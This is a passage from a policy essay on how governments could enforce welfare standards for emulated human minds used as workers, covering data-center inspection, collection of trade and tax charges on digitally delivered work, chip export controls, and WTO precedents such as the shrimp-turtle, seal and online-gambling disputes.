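The methods that rely on people are closer to ready, but they might suit emulations worst. They depend on the chance that one of the hundreds of people involved in a large AI project will talk. Baker and colleagues note that automation could reduce the number of people involved. A company staffed by emulations might have very few humans to interview. The emulations would know how their employer treats them, but the employer controls their connection to the outside world. It could also delete a worker that complained and restart it from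 a copy made before the mistreatment. The restarted worker would have no memory of the mistreatment and would sincerely tell inspectors that none had occurred.

Another proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), would put a device on every data cable between a data center and the outside world. The device would compute a hash of all the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later demand the original data, check it against the fingerprint and examine it in a facility that protects its confidentiality. The proposal also includes a gateway to block hidden signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of the traffic. The system is so far only a design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers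 for a few months.

For emulations, this would help to show which data center a piece of work came from, which is information a product-level charge requires. It would also make a secret workforce much less profitable, because the employer could not send the work out without leaving a trace. It would not show whether the workers had any rest, since rest produces no traffic.

### An inspector that forgets

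The most thorough inspection would let the inspector read everything in the data center, including the workers' minds. No employer would agree to that if the inspector could then sell what it learned. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind that would have full access, report whether anything criminal was going on, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson has a similar idea for police work, using short-lived copies of emulated minds called spurs.

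Shulman's 2010 paper describes in more detail how governments that distrust each other might do this. Each government would contribute copies of emulations it trusts to a joint inspection team. The team would run inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering, and every member would see the same information. Each member could raise the alarm independently, so no government could silence the team by controlling one of its members. The team's messages to the outside would be public and too short to hide a code in. The governments would regularly return the team to an earlier saved state, which would erase what its members had seen.

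The limit on messages is quite strong protection. A pass-or-fail verdict carries one bit of information, so even if a dishonest inspector used its verdicts as a code, 1,000 inspections would reveal at most 1,000 bits, or about 125 letters of text. An emulated workforce's file would be vastly larger.

The cost also looks manageable if only a sample of the records is checked. Suppose the inspector costs $1.00 per subjective hour, like the workers, and takes one subjective hour to review each hour of their records. Checking all 10,000 hours of the job in the example would cost $10,000, four times the charge at stake, but checking a random 1 percent sample would cost $100. An inspector running at 100 times human speed could finish that sample in an hour.

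Emulated inspectors are speculative, but they require little technology beyond what the problem already assumes, since a world with emulated workers could also have emulated inspectors. It is harder to ensure that the inspector sees the real data center. The employer owns the hardware on which the inspector runs and could feed it false records, so somebody still has to secure the chips. Bostrom and Shulman raise a related worry that if two rivals build software together to enforce a treaty, and one is much better at programming, it could plant a flaw that the other fails to find. A small country inspecting a technological leader would have reason to worry about this.

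An employer that fails an inspection would also want to appeal, and by then the inspector would have forgotten why the employer failed. The parties could seal a copy of the records and let a second team, from different countries, examine them.

Finally, the inspector is also an emulated worker, and its employer runs it for a short job and then deletes or resets it, which a strict floor might prohibit. Lawmakers could exempt inspectors who had freely agreed to this, but employers can manufacture that sort of consent. Lawmakers could instead let inspectors keep their memories and retire in a sealed facility, which would be kinder but less secure.

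### What encryption and hidden facilities defeat

Encryption can make much of this evidence unreadable. Baker and colleagues note that intercepting the data between chips is useful only if the data is unencrypted or the owner shares the key. No technical method here can force an unwilling owner to do so. Bostrom and Shulman expect that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide in a digital economy, while digital inspectors make others easier to check. An inspector who cannot decrypt an emulation's file can tell that the computers are busy but not whether anybody is suffering in them.

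Hidden facilities are a bigger problem, because an inspector can ask for the key only to a computer it knows exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares three tasks: supervising known data centers, tracking newly made chips, and finding undeclared data centers. It argues that as facilities get smaller, finding undeclared ones is the first task to fail. It measures size in units of the H100, an advanced AI chip made by Nvidia.

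| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Approximate power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most facilities with 10,000 or more chips if the owners did not try to hide them. That threshold comes from a single analysis of satellite images, which detected every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. If the owners do try to hide a facility, Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that investigators could not trace the owners of about a million of the world's roughly 20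 million advanced AI chips.

These figures are a bigger problem for protecting the workers than for trade policy. An AI treaty can ignore small facilities if building a dangerous system takes a large one, but ten emulations in a container can suffer as much as ten anywhere else. A single container would not take much business from producers who obey the rules, though, and a thousand would be harder to hide.

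Tracking chips from the factory is more promising than searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips and that only three companies make the special memory they need. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips. But both proposals concern specialized AI chips. If emulations ran well on ordinary processors, governments would have to track a far larger and more scattered supply.

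A hidden site still has to sell its work. Under a product-level charge, work with no verified origin would be charged the default rate, so hiding alone would not save the owner any money. To avoid that rate, the owner would have to pass the work off as the output of a respectable data center. Chip counts would limit this fraud. The center in the earlier example could run at most 72,000 subjective hours of emulation a month, so if it claimed to have sold 100,000 hours of work, inspectors would know that some came from elsewhere.

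All of this requires governments to let inspectors in, and lax jurisdictions have an obvious reason to refuse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control during the Cold War, and that American drug companies later lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. It recommends inspecting only the largest groups of computers. Welfare inspectors could start with those too, though employers might respond by spreading their workers over smaller sites.

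A trade penalty can still work when inspectors are refused entry. Baker and colleagues observe that a treaty can count a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. An importing country could do the same by applying the default charge or the country-level penalty to anyone who turned inspectors away. This would sometimes penalize a good employer whose government had refused inspection, so it would be fairer to let individual companies invite inspectors in, if their governments allowed it.

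## Where could a charge be collected when the work arrives over a network?

Indian steel reaches Europe by ship, with papers that name the mill, the product and the price, and customs officers can hold the cargo until somebody pays the charge. Work done by emulations reaches its buyer in seconds without passing a customs post, and the authorities may not know who did it, where, or what it is worth. Governments face this problem when they tax digital services, and they have learned to collect from buyers, sellers and the companies in between. Nobody appears to have adapted these methods to a charge for the treatment of workers. The methods work best when the tax depends only on the price and the customer's location, but a welfare charge would also depend on how the emulations were treated inside a foreign data center.

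### How much trade arrives this way

The World Trade Organization (WTO) estimates in *Global Trade Outlook 2026* (2026) that exports of digitally delivered services, which include finance, software and professional advice, were worth $5.26 trillion in 2025. That was 15.2 percent of world exports of goods and services, and 10 percent more than in 2024. Exports of computer services, an overlapping category, were worth $1.22 trillion, more than twice their value in 2019.

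Statisticians have no customs records for this trade. They mostly rely on what companies and banks report about payments to and from other countries, then estimate how much of each service was delivered over a network. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, uses a broader category in *Digital economy and technology* (2026), which counts services that a company could deliver online whether or not it does. An architect, for example, can email drawings or fly out with them. Exports in this category were about $5.5 trillion, or 56 percent of all services exports. The figures for the broader and narrower categories come from different releases, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much work is still delivered in person.

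Neither figure shows how the exporter produced the service. The WTO points out that this makes it impossible to identify exports made with AI, so its staff made an experimental estimate for the EU. They combined export data with surveys of whether companies use AI, and put AI-enabled exports in four sectors at over $525 billion in 2024, up from $230 billion in 2022. Governments could estimate exports of emulated work in the same way and use the result to forecast revenue. But they couldn't use it to calculate what an importer owes, because knowing that a company uses emulations is little help in working out how much of their work went into a particular export.

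### Why customs duties are a poor fit

The most direct approach would be a customs duty on the file itself. For almost 28 years, WTO members promised not to impose one. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) traces this promise, known as the e-commerce moratorium, to a declaration of May 1998. Members renewed it roughly every two years. They could not enforce this political commitment through the WTO's dispute system, but no member ever charged such a duty.

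In 2024 WTO members agreed that the moratorium would end at their next ministerial conference or on March 31, 2026, whichever came first. At that conference, in Cameroon, the United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted two years. The moratorium lapsed. The Office of the US Trade Representative blamed Brazil and Türkiye in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), which says 164 members accepted the longer extension. According to McLoone's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026), Türkiye said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but the General Council met in October without reviving the moratorium.

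Smaller groups have made their own promises. The United States and 18 other members pledged not to charge one another duties on electronic transmissions from May 8, as The Nation Thailand reported, and Jose counts 23 participants by the end of that month. A group of 67 members, including some from the May pact, has an Agreement on Electronic Commerce with a similar promise, which it expects to be permanent. The group wants to add the agreement to the WTO's rules, but other members are blocking this. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes a long argument over whether the group may use WTO staff and institutions in the meantime. The agreement must still pass through national procedures. Switzerland, for example, is consulting on it until January 28, 2027, according to Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*.

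Both groups define the promise broadly. Under the old moratorium, India, South Africa and Indonesia argued that members had agreed only not to tax the signal, and could still tax the film or software it carried. Indonesia created a customs heading for software sent online, with a duty of zero. The new promises cover the content as well as the signal, so they would rule out a customs duty on emulated work from another participant. A lax jurisdiction would therefore have a reason to join whichever pacts its customers belong to. Countries outside these pacts are not bound by the promises.

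The practical obstacles are at least as serious. Jose says customs officials would have to establish what the product is, what it is worth, when it was imported and where it came from. They have little experience of doing this for a file. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells, in *MC14*, expect the lapse to have little immediate effect, partly because governments need time to set up the legal means of collecting duties. Jose also says a "duty" on digital imports might in practice be a tax on what people consume or what sellers earn, and governments have much more experience with those taxes.

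### Charging the business that buys the work

Most countries have a value-added tax (VAT), which businesses collect at each stage of production and consumers ultimately pay. When a business buys a service from abroad, the buyer, rather than the seller, usually reports the tax. This is called the reverse charge.

Suppose a manufacturer buys a $10,000 design for a water pump from a foreign company, and VAT is 20 percent. The manufacturer reports $2,000 of tax on the design and, on the same return, claims the $2,000 back as tax on a business expense. It pays nothing at this stage, so it would save nothing by hiding the purchase. The government collects its money when the manufacturer sells pumps to consumers and charges 20 percent on the full price.

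The reverse charge therefore needs little policing. It works least well with buyers such as banks and hospitals, which often can't reclaim all their VAT and so save money by hiding a purchase.

With a welfare charge, every buyer would be in the bank's position. Suppose the design took 10,000 subjective hours and the emulations had no rest. At the earlier rate of 25 cents an hour, the charge is $2,500. The government can't let the manufacturer reclaim it, because then nobody would pay. So the manufacturer saves $2,500 by concealing the purchase, or by reporting it and claiming that human engineers did the work.

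A government could discourage concealment through its tax on profits. A manufacturer normally deducts the cost of a design from its taxable profit, so at a tax rate of 25 percent, deducting $10,000 saves it $2,500. If the government allowed the deduction only for purchases also reported for the welfare charge, hiding a purchase would cost the manufacturer as much as it saved. The manufacturer could still lie about who did the work, so the tax authority would have to presume that unverified work from a lax jurisdiction was done by emulations without rest, and apply the default charge. This would burden human engineers there, who would have to prove that they were human.

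### Charging the foreign seller

Consumers don't file VAT returns, so many governments make foreign sellers of digital services register and collect the tax. A company outside the EU can register in one EU country, charge each customer the VAT rate of the country they live in, and file a single return for the whole EU. It works out where customers live from evidence such as billing addresses, bank details and the location of their internet connection.

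Malay Mail's *What the WTO e‑commerce moratorium is* (2026) cites an UNCTAD paper that estimated developing countries' potential loss of tariff revenue from the moratorium at $10 billion in 2017. It also cites an OECD study which found that VAT or a similar tax on imported digital services could largely offset the loss. Jose notes that many developing countries lack strong tax systems and would rather charge customs duties if they could.

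Large sellers tend to comply because they have a reputation and local business to protect. A government has much less hold over a small foreign company with no staff or property in the country, and may not even know the company exists.

The seller could collect a welfare charge because it knows how many hours its emulations worked and how much rest they had, but it also gains the most from misreporting those figures. VAT officials can check a seller's declared sales against its customers' payments, but they have no similar outside record of hours and rest. A seller that wanted to pay less than the default charge would therefore need an inspector's report from the data center.

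### Asking platforms and payment firms to collect

Tax authorities prefer to deal with a few large companies rather than thousands of small ones. The EU generally treats an app store as the seller of the apps it carries, so the store accounts for the VAT instead of the developers. A website where clients hire emulated workers could collect a welfare charge in the same way. It could ask each employer for a verified record of how it treats its workers, and add the default charge to the bill of any that didn't supply one. But large companies often contract for services directly instead of using a marketplace.

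Payment firms handle many of those sales too. Since 2024 the EU has required them to report anyone who receives more than 25 cross-border payments in a quarter, which helps officials find sellers that should have registered for VAT. Argentina makes card companies collect the VAT themselves on payments to foreign digital services. A company that sells two expensive pump designs a year would not reach the EU's reporting threshold, but a welfare authority could set a lower one.

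A payment firm knows who paid whom, how much and when, but not how many hours of work the payment bought, so it couldn't calculate a product-level charge. It could much more easily apply a country-level penalty, such as 5 percent of every payment for services to a lax jurisdiction, which would be $500 on the pump design. The penalty would also apply to the services of human translators and accountants in that jurisdiction, but Nordhaus's tariff is meant to be just as indiscriminate.

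### Taxing large firms on their local revenue

Several countries have digital services taxes, which take a small percentage of the revenue large technology companies earn from local users. France has charged 3 percent since 2019 and the United Kingdom 2 percent since 2020. Because these taxes apply to revenue rather than profit, a company can't avoid them by recording its profits in another country. A government could impose a similar tax on large companies that run emulations in lax jurisdictions, without tracing any particular piece of work.

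At these rates the tax would not offset what a producer saves by denying workers rest. A 3 percent tax on a $10,000 design is $300, but the producer has saved $2,500, so the rate would have to be 25 percent to cancel the saving. A tax of a few percent would be closer in size to Nordhaus's penalty for staying outside the club. The tax would also miss small producers, because digital services taxes usually apply only above a high revenue threshold.

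Digital services taxes have provoked strong opposition from the United States, whose companies pay much of the money. Jose reports that the US has threatened and used trade measures in response under Section 301 of its Trade Act, which allows tariffs over foreign practices the US considers unfair. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

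The US has also asked for promises in advance. KPMG's *Trade agreement frameworks include commitments to refrain from discrimination* (2025) quotes several deals, including one in which Ecuador agreed not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. Jose cites an analysis of American deals with nine trading partners, which found that the US sought digital commitments by threatening higher tariffs on other trade and did not offer to open its own market in return.

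A tax on emulation companies requires the least information about the work, but it may carry the most political risk. It might provoke less anger if domestic companies paid it on the same terms. But if the largest companies came from one powerful country, its government could still retaliate with tariffs on goods such as cars or wine, whatever the purpose of the tax.

### One pump design, three ways in

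Collecting a charge at any of these points requires somebody to see the sale and describe it correctly, which can easily fail, as the pump design shows. A company in a lax jurisdiction produces the design for $10,000, with 10,000 subjective hours of work and no rest. The same design would cost $12,500 in a member country (one in a club with a welfare floor).

| How the design arrives | Charge due | Who could collect it | How it escapes |
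|---|---|---|---|
| Sold directly to a manufacturer | $2,500 | The manufacturer's tax authority | Somebody claims that humans did the work |
| Resold by a company in another member country | $2,500 | The reseller's tax authority | The reseller passes the design off as its own |
| Built into 10,000 pumps made elsewhere | 25 cents per pump | Customs | Nothing in the pump shows who designed it |

The direct sale is the easiest to detect, because the manufacturer in a member country pays a supplier in a lax jurisdiction and has an invoice from there. If the tax authority assumes the worst about unverified work, anyone who falsely claims that human engineers did it has to fake the evidence too.

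Relabeling removes that warning sign. The lax producer sells the design to a small company in a second member country, which puts its own name on it and resells it for $10,500. The manufacturer's records show an ordinary purchase from another member, and the manufacturer has paid $2,000 less than an honest domestic producer would charge. The reseller should have paid the $2,500 charge when it bought the design. If its government doesn't check, the other members can't easily recover the money, because they don't charge one another, so poor collection in one member weakens the charge for the whole club.

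The chip counts described earlier would expose a reseller that falsely claimed to have run its own emulations, but not one that claimed its human engineers had done the work. Catching the second kind would require interviewing the engineers.

A reseller can also do some of the work itself. Suppose emulations in the second member country, with proper rest, do 4,000 of the 10,000 hours. The charge on the remaining 6,000 hours should be $1,500. But trade agreements often treat a product as coming entirely from one country once enough of the production has happened there. If the threshold were 40 percent of the hours, the whole design would count as a member's work and nobody would pay the charge.

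Governments have only begun to write rules of origin for digital products. Jose cites the African Continental Free Trade Area, whose members have agreed not to charge customs duties on digital products that originate in another member. An annex sets the criteria for origin. It would be better to base a welfare charge on the hours of emulated work done in lax jurisdictions, regardless of where the product was finished. Each reseller would then have to pass on a record of those hours with the product, much as importers of steel goods need emissions data from the mill.

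The third route uses physical goods, which do pass through customs. The lax producer sends the design to a factory in a country that has no emulations and isn't in the club. The factory makes 10,000 pumps and sells them to members for $200 each. Each pump contains one hour of unrested work, so the charge is 25 cents, or about an eighth of 1 percent of the price. Even if customs officers had paperwork they could trust, collecting 25 cents a pump would hardly be worth the effort.

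For mass-produced goods, members could reasonably ignore this. The EU's test for extending CBAM to new products requires carbon to make up at least 5 percent of the cost, and a 25-cent charge would easily fail a similar test. But if the factory used the design for a single $40,000 machine built to order, the same $2,500 would be 6.25 percent of the price. Members might therefore apply the charge to custom-built equipment but not to ordinary pumps.

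The amounts could still add up, because services made up 71 percent of the intermediate inputs used in production worldwide in 2022, according to eTrade for all's *Digital services exports are growing fast*. That figure includes logistics and finance as well as design, and emulations would do only part of this work.

A country-level tariff would be harsher and less reliable for this route. If the factory were in the lax jurisdiction, a 5 percent tariff would collect $10 per pump, 40 times the charge for the missing rest. If the factory were in a third country, the tariff would collect nothing, even though the design was the same. To close that gap, members would have to ask every country outside the club where its designs came from.

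### Work that nobody pays for

The lax producer could also give the design away and earn its money from spare parts. A charge set as a percentage of the price would then be zero. A charge based on hours would still be $2,500, but there would be no invoice to attach it to. If 1,000 manufacturers downloaded the design and shared the charge equally, each would owe $2.50. A producer in a member country that had spent $12,500 on a similar design would struggle to sell it at any price.

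Spare parts arrive as goods, so customs officers could collect a charge on them. Free software paid for by advertising would be harder to charge, though a tax on local advertising revenue, like the French one, could cover some of the income.

When a company does the work internally, there is no purchase on which to collect a charge. A bank based in a member country might, for example, run its accounts department as emulations in its own data center in a lax jurisdiction. EU VAT rules generally ignore services that a company's foreign branch provides to its head office, because a company can't sell to itself. If the data center belongs to a separate subsidiary, tax authorities require the two companies to set a price for the work when taxing profits, so there is at least a record to start from.

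For companies like this bank, it would be simpler for the member country's government to require them to meet the floor wherever they run emulations, because the bank's head office, managers and much of its property are in the country. The government would still need evidence from the data center, but it could fine the bank for refusing to provide any. It would have no way to enforce this against a foreign bank with no presence in the country.

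In some cases the work never crosses the border. A trading firm in a lax jurisdiction could use emulations to decide which shares to buy on a member country's stock exchange, and send only the orders across. Rival firms that pay for their workers' rest would lose business or profits to it, but nobody would have imported a service, so there would be nothing to charge at any of the collection points above.

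### Restricting the hardware instead

The trading firm does need computers, which, unlike its work, have to be physically shipped. Members of a club could refuse to export advanced chips to lax jurisdictions. This would affect emulated work however it was sold or used, even if it was free. It would go further than the ozone treaty, whose members promised only to discourage exports of technology.

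The United States has used export controls against China, though for security rather than labor standards. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) notes that officials may use export controls to press other governments to change their behavior. She calls the American case extreme because the US has limited China's access to chips, personal data and capital.

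The controls have been hard to make effective. The US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed slower chips that fell just within the limits, and a year later the US extended the rules to cover them. American prosecutors have since charged people with using false paperwork to send restricted chips to China through other countries. A welfare charge would face similar relabeling, but of work delivered over a network rather than physical goods. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that investigators could not trace the owners of about a million advanced chips, which suggests there is a lot of room for smuggling, although untraced chips have not necessarily been smuggled.

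Governments also face commercial pressure to relax the controls. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. A club that restricted chips to protect emulations would face similar pressure from its own manufacturers, and would probably have weaker arguments for resisting it than national security.

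Smuggling might nevertheless do less damage to a welfare policy than to a security policy. A government that fears a military use of AI has reason to worry about any large shipment that gets through, while a club that wants to stop undercutting only has to make computing expensive enough in the lax jurisdiction to cancel the saving from denying rest. In the running example, that saving is 25 cents on an hour that costs $1.00. If hardware accounts for 60 cents of the dollar and electricity and cooling for the rest, smuggled hardware would have to cost about 42 percent more than legal hardware to cancel it. A premium of that size is conceivable because smugglers take risks and pay middlemen, but it would depend on how hard governments tried to catch them.

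Renting is a serious gap in controls meant to deny China computing power, because a company that can't import restricted chips may be able to rent time on them in a foreign data center. It would be a smaller gap here, because if a lax producer rented chips in a member country, its emulations would run where the welfare floor applies. Renting would help the producer only if the data center was in another lax jurisdiction.

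Export controls would work slowly against a country that already had plenty of hardware. If chips last five years and their ages are evenly spread, a country that can't replace any still has 60 percent of its stock after two years. The country would also have time to develop its own chips. Aaronson describes how China used subsidies and research funding to build up its AI industry after publishing a national plan in 2017, well before the American chip controls.

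The policy also depends on who joins the club. Nordhaus's tariff needs members with large markets, while a chip ban needs countries with chip manufacturers. The WTO estimates that Asia accounted for 62 percent of trade in "AI-enabling" goods such as semiconductors and processors in 2025. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, so a ban by European countries would achieve little without Taiwan's cooperation. With that cooperation, even a fairly small club could have considerable influence, unless emulations ran well on ordinary processors that many more companies can make.

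The main objection to a complete ban is that it would harm people who have nothing to do with emulations, because hospitals, universities and weather forecasters use the same chips. Aaronson also warns that limiting other countries' access to the building blocks of AI can conflict with the trade principle of non-discrimination and reduce trust between governments. A welfare club would need that trust for its inspections.

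Members could reduce this harm by selling chips to any data center that agreed to inspection, and to no others. A hospital could accept inspection with little difficulty if inspectors protected its patients' records. An employer of emulations would choose between letting inspectors in and buying its next chips at smugglers' prices. Conditional sales seem better than a general ban because they would help produce the evidence that every other collection point lacks. They would fail where the government kept inspectors out, and hospitals there would lose their supply along with everyone else.

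## Would trade law allow it?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules would probably allow a charge on individual imports of emulated work if club members applied it evenly and let foreign producers prove that they met the welfare floor. A uniform tariff on all imports from a lax jurisdiction would almost certainly break those rules and be much harder to justify. No trade tribunal has ruled on emulations, so both judgments are inferences from disputes about turtles, seals and online betting. Rulings are hard to enforce because the WTO's appeals court has not functioned since December 2019.

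### Equal treatment and how a product was made

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, which would include most emulated work sold over a network. Down To Earth's *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* describes the two principles behind WTO law. A member must treat all its trading partners equally (most-favored-nation treatment), and it must not treat imports worse than domestic products (national treatment). Members have also agreed to cap their tariffs on goods.

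Suppose a country's tariff ceiling for wine is 10 percent and it already charges that much. An extra 5 percent on wine from a lax jurisdiction would exceed the ceiling. If the country charged only 3 percent, the extra duty would fit under the ceiling but would still be unequal treatment, unless the country also charged 8 percent on wine from everywhere else.

Under GATS, the duty to treat trading partners equally applies to nearly all services, but national treatment applies only in the sectors a member has listed. A country that hasn't listed engineering design can favor its own pump designers over foreign ones, but it generally can't favor French designers over Brazilian ones.

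Both duties apply to "like" products, which causes trouble for measures based on how a product was made. Two pump designs may do the same job and compete for the same customers, even if one employer gave its emulations rest and the other deleted them. In 1991 a GATT panel ruled against an American ban on Mexican tuna caught in nets that killed dolphins, partly because the fishing method didn't affect the tuna as a product. GATT's members never adopted the ruling, but a tribunal would probably still treat the two pump designs as "like" products. The importing country would then need an exception.

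The exceptions in Article XX of GATT cover measures necessary to protect public morals or the life and health of humans, animals and plants, and measures relating to prison labor or the conservation of natural resources. Article XIV of GATS also covers morals, life and health, and adds public order, but omits prison labor and conservation. A measure that fits an exception must also satisfy the relevant article's opening paragraph, known as the chapeau. The chapeau forbids disguised restrictions on trade and arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries in similar conditions.

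### Shrimp and sea turtles

In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. To be certified, a country generally had to make its trawlers use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape from the net. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained, and a panel held that no exception could justify making market access depend on another government's conservation policy.

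The WTO's appeals court, the Appellate Body, reversed that finding in 1998. It reasoned that such conditions may be a common feature of the measures Article XX covers, so ruling them out in advance would make most of the exceptions useless. This is probably the most helpful finding for a welfare floor, because the floor would also make market access depend on what happens abroad.

The Appellate Body declined to say whether Article XX has a territorial limit, noting that the turtles migrated through American waters, which gave the United States a sufficient connection to them. An emulation in a foreign data center might never enter the importing country, so it might not have a similar connection.

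The United States still lost, because of how it applied the ban. Officials required other countries to adopt essentially the American program, without asking whether it suited local conditions. They turned away shrimp caught with the right devices if it came from an uncertified country. They also gave 14 countries in the Caribbean region three years to adapt but gave the complainants only four months. And they negotiated seriously with some exporting countries but not others.

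The United States then made its rules more flexible and offered to negotiate with the countries it had neglected. Malaysia challenged the ban again, and Pruzin (2001) reported that the Appellate Body rejected the challenge. A club with a welfare floor would therefore be wise to invite every affected country to negotiate, give them all the same time to adapt, and accept different laws that protect emulations equally well.

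### Seals and public morals

The EU banned most seal products in 2009 because many Europeans considered the hunts cruel. It made exceptions for hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities, and for hunts to manage marine resources. Canada and Norway complained.

According to the WTO's case summary, *EC* (2021), the Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals. But the indigenous exception gave seal products from Greenland better access than those from Canada and Norway, and the EU had not shown that this satisfied the chapeau. When Canada pointed to comparable suffering in slaughterhouses, the Appellate Body replied that members may set different levels of protection for similar moral concerns. A country might therefore be able to protect emulations before deciding what to do about other digital minds.

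*WTO Seals* (2014), a post on a trade-law blog, argues that the EU could easily fix the remaining faults. It says that the Appellate Body required only a reasonable effort, since no regulation can prevent all abuse, and that some of the changes would further improve seal welfare. The EU tightened its exceptions in 2015 and kept the ban.

### Online gambling

The trade dispute most similar to one over emulated work concerned services delivered over the internet. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, which had a large online gambling industry, complained that American laws stopped its companies from taking bets from American customers. The United States had listed recreational services among its GATS commitments, and in 2005 the Appellate Body held that those services included gambling. A complete ban on remote supply amounted to a quota of zero, which broke the commitment.

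The Appellate Body nevertheless accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals or public order, given concerns about money laundering, fraud and gambling by children. The United States lost on the narrower ground that it hadn't shown its ban applied equally to domestic companies. Another American law appeared to let them take remote bets on horse races.

The ruling suggests that a country can restrict a service supplied over a network to protect public morals, but that a single exemption for domestic firms can defeat this defense. If a country let its own banks run emulations without rest during busy periods, for example, foreign banks could demand the same treatment.

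### Person, animal or machine

Trade law has no category for emulations. A tribunal would probably start with how the importing country classified them, because the public morals exception lets each member apply its own values. A jurisdiction with lax rules could not defeat the exception just by calling its emulated workers software.

The moral case would be strongest if the importing country treated emulations as persons, because it could then compare their treatment to slavery. The exception for human life and health might also apply, though GATT dates from 1947 and was not written with software in mind. In the shrimp case, the Appellate Body read "natural resources" in light of contemporary concerns and decided that the phrase included living creatures. A tribunal might extend "human" in the same way, but probably only after many governments had done so in their own laws.

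The exception for prison labor is the only one in GATT that mentions a kind of worker. An emulation that can't leave its owner's computer is in some ways like a prisoner, but a tribunal might well limit the exception to actual prisons. The exception wouldn't help with services, because GATS doesn't include it.

Treating emulations as persons also has a legal disadvantage. At a 1996 conference in Singapore, WTO members rejected the use of labor standards for protectionist purposes and agreed not to question the comparative advantage of low-wage countries. A lax jurisdiction could argue that its emulations are just low-wage workers. The club would then have to show that it objected to something worse than low pay, such as forced copying. A minimum-wage rule would be harder to defend than a rule requiring consent.

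If emulations counted as persons, sending one to another country as a file might count as sending a worker there. GATS treats the temporary movement of workers separately from services delivered over a network, and countries have made far fewer commitments on the movement of workers. They could therefore restrict visiting emulations more easily than the work of emulations that stayed abroad.

If a government classified emulations as animals, the seal ruling would be the obvious precedent. That ruling would support rules against suffering, and perhaps a right to rest. But most countries let people own animals, put them to work and kill them, so the government would struggle to argue that its public morals required paying emulations or getting their consent.

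If emulations counted as machines, the exception for life and health would almost certainly not apply. The public morals exception still could, because it protects the moral beliefs of people in the importing country. But a government would have trouble showing that its citizens considered mistreating emulations a serious wrong if its own law treated emulations like ordinary software. However emulations were classified, the best evidence of that belief would be strict minimum welfare standards that the government enforced at home.

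### A charge on each import

A product-level charge has one legal weakness that CBAM does not. GATT lets a country charge imports the equivalent of a tax on like domestic products. European steelmakers buy some of their emission allowances from governments, so the EU can argue that importers are making a matching payment. An employer that obeys a welfare floor pays the government nothing. In the pump example, the employer's $2,500 goes to hardware for resting workers, so a $2,500 charge on the foreign design would look like a tax on imports alone.

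A government could instead tax every unrested hour at 25 cents, wherever the emulation worked. But if domestic law also prohibited unrested work, no domestic producer would owe the tax, and exporters could call it a disguised tariff. A ban on selling any unrested work, like California's rule on pork from tightly confined pigs, would more clearly treat domestic and foreign producers alike, but it would restrict trade more.

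Under any of these designs, the importing country would probably have to rely on the public morals exception. It would have a good argument that the charge is milder than the seal ban and falls to zero for a producer that meets the floor. The stated purpose would matter, because the exception protects morals, not domestic companies. Ministers who promised to save local jobs from cheap emulations would give the other side evidence of a disguised trade restriction. Leakage is a safer argument if the government presents it as a threat to the welfare floor.

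Default values are another risk. Two producers with identical practices but no verified figures could owe different amounts if they are in different countries, as steel mills can under CBAM. In a 1996 dispute over gasoline, the United States let domestic refiners use their own pollution records but made foreign refiners use an average figure, arguing that foreign records were hard to verify. The Appellate Body ruled against it, partly because it had not done enough to seek cooperation from the governments of Venezuela and Brazil. An authority that let every producer replace the default with verified figures would have a stronger legal case. If a foreign government refused to admit inspectors, using the default would be easier to justify because no better figure could be verified.

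A member might also want to compensate its exporters, since a border charge doesn't help them in foreign markets. WTO rules prohibit subsidies that depend on exporting goods. GATS has no equivalent ban for services, so the member could probably subsidize exports of emulated work itself, but not exports of goods such as pumps.

### A tariff on everything a country sells

A uniform penalty tariff would depend on a product's country of origin, which conflicts directly with most-favored-nation treatment. It would also exceed many tariff ceilings. A similar penalty on payments for services would break the GATS duty to treat trading partners equally.

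The public morals exception would be hard to use because most of the penalized products would have nothing to do with emulations. In 2020 the United States defended its tariffs on a wide range of Chinese goods before a WTO panel as a response to theft and unfair competition. The panel accepted that these could be matters of public morals, but found that the United States had not adequately explained how taxing the chosen goods would protect public morals. A club would have the same difficulty justifying a tariff on an unrelated product such as wine.

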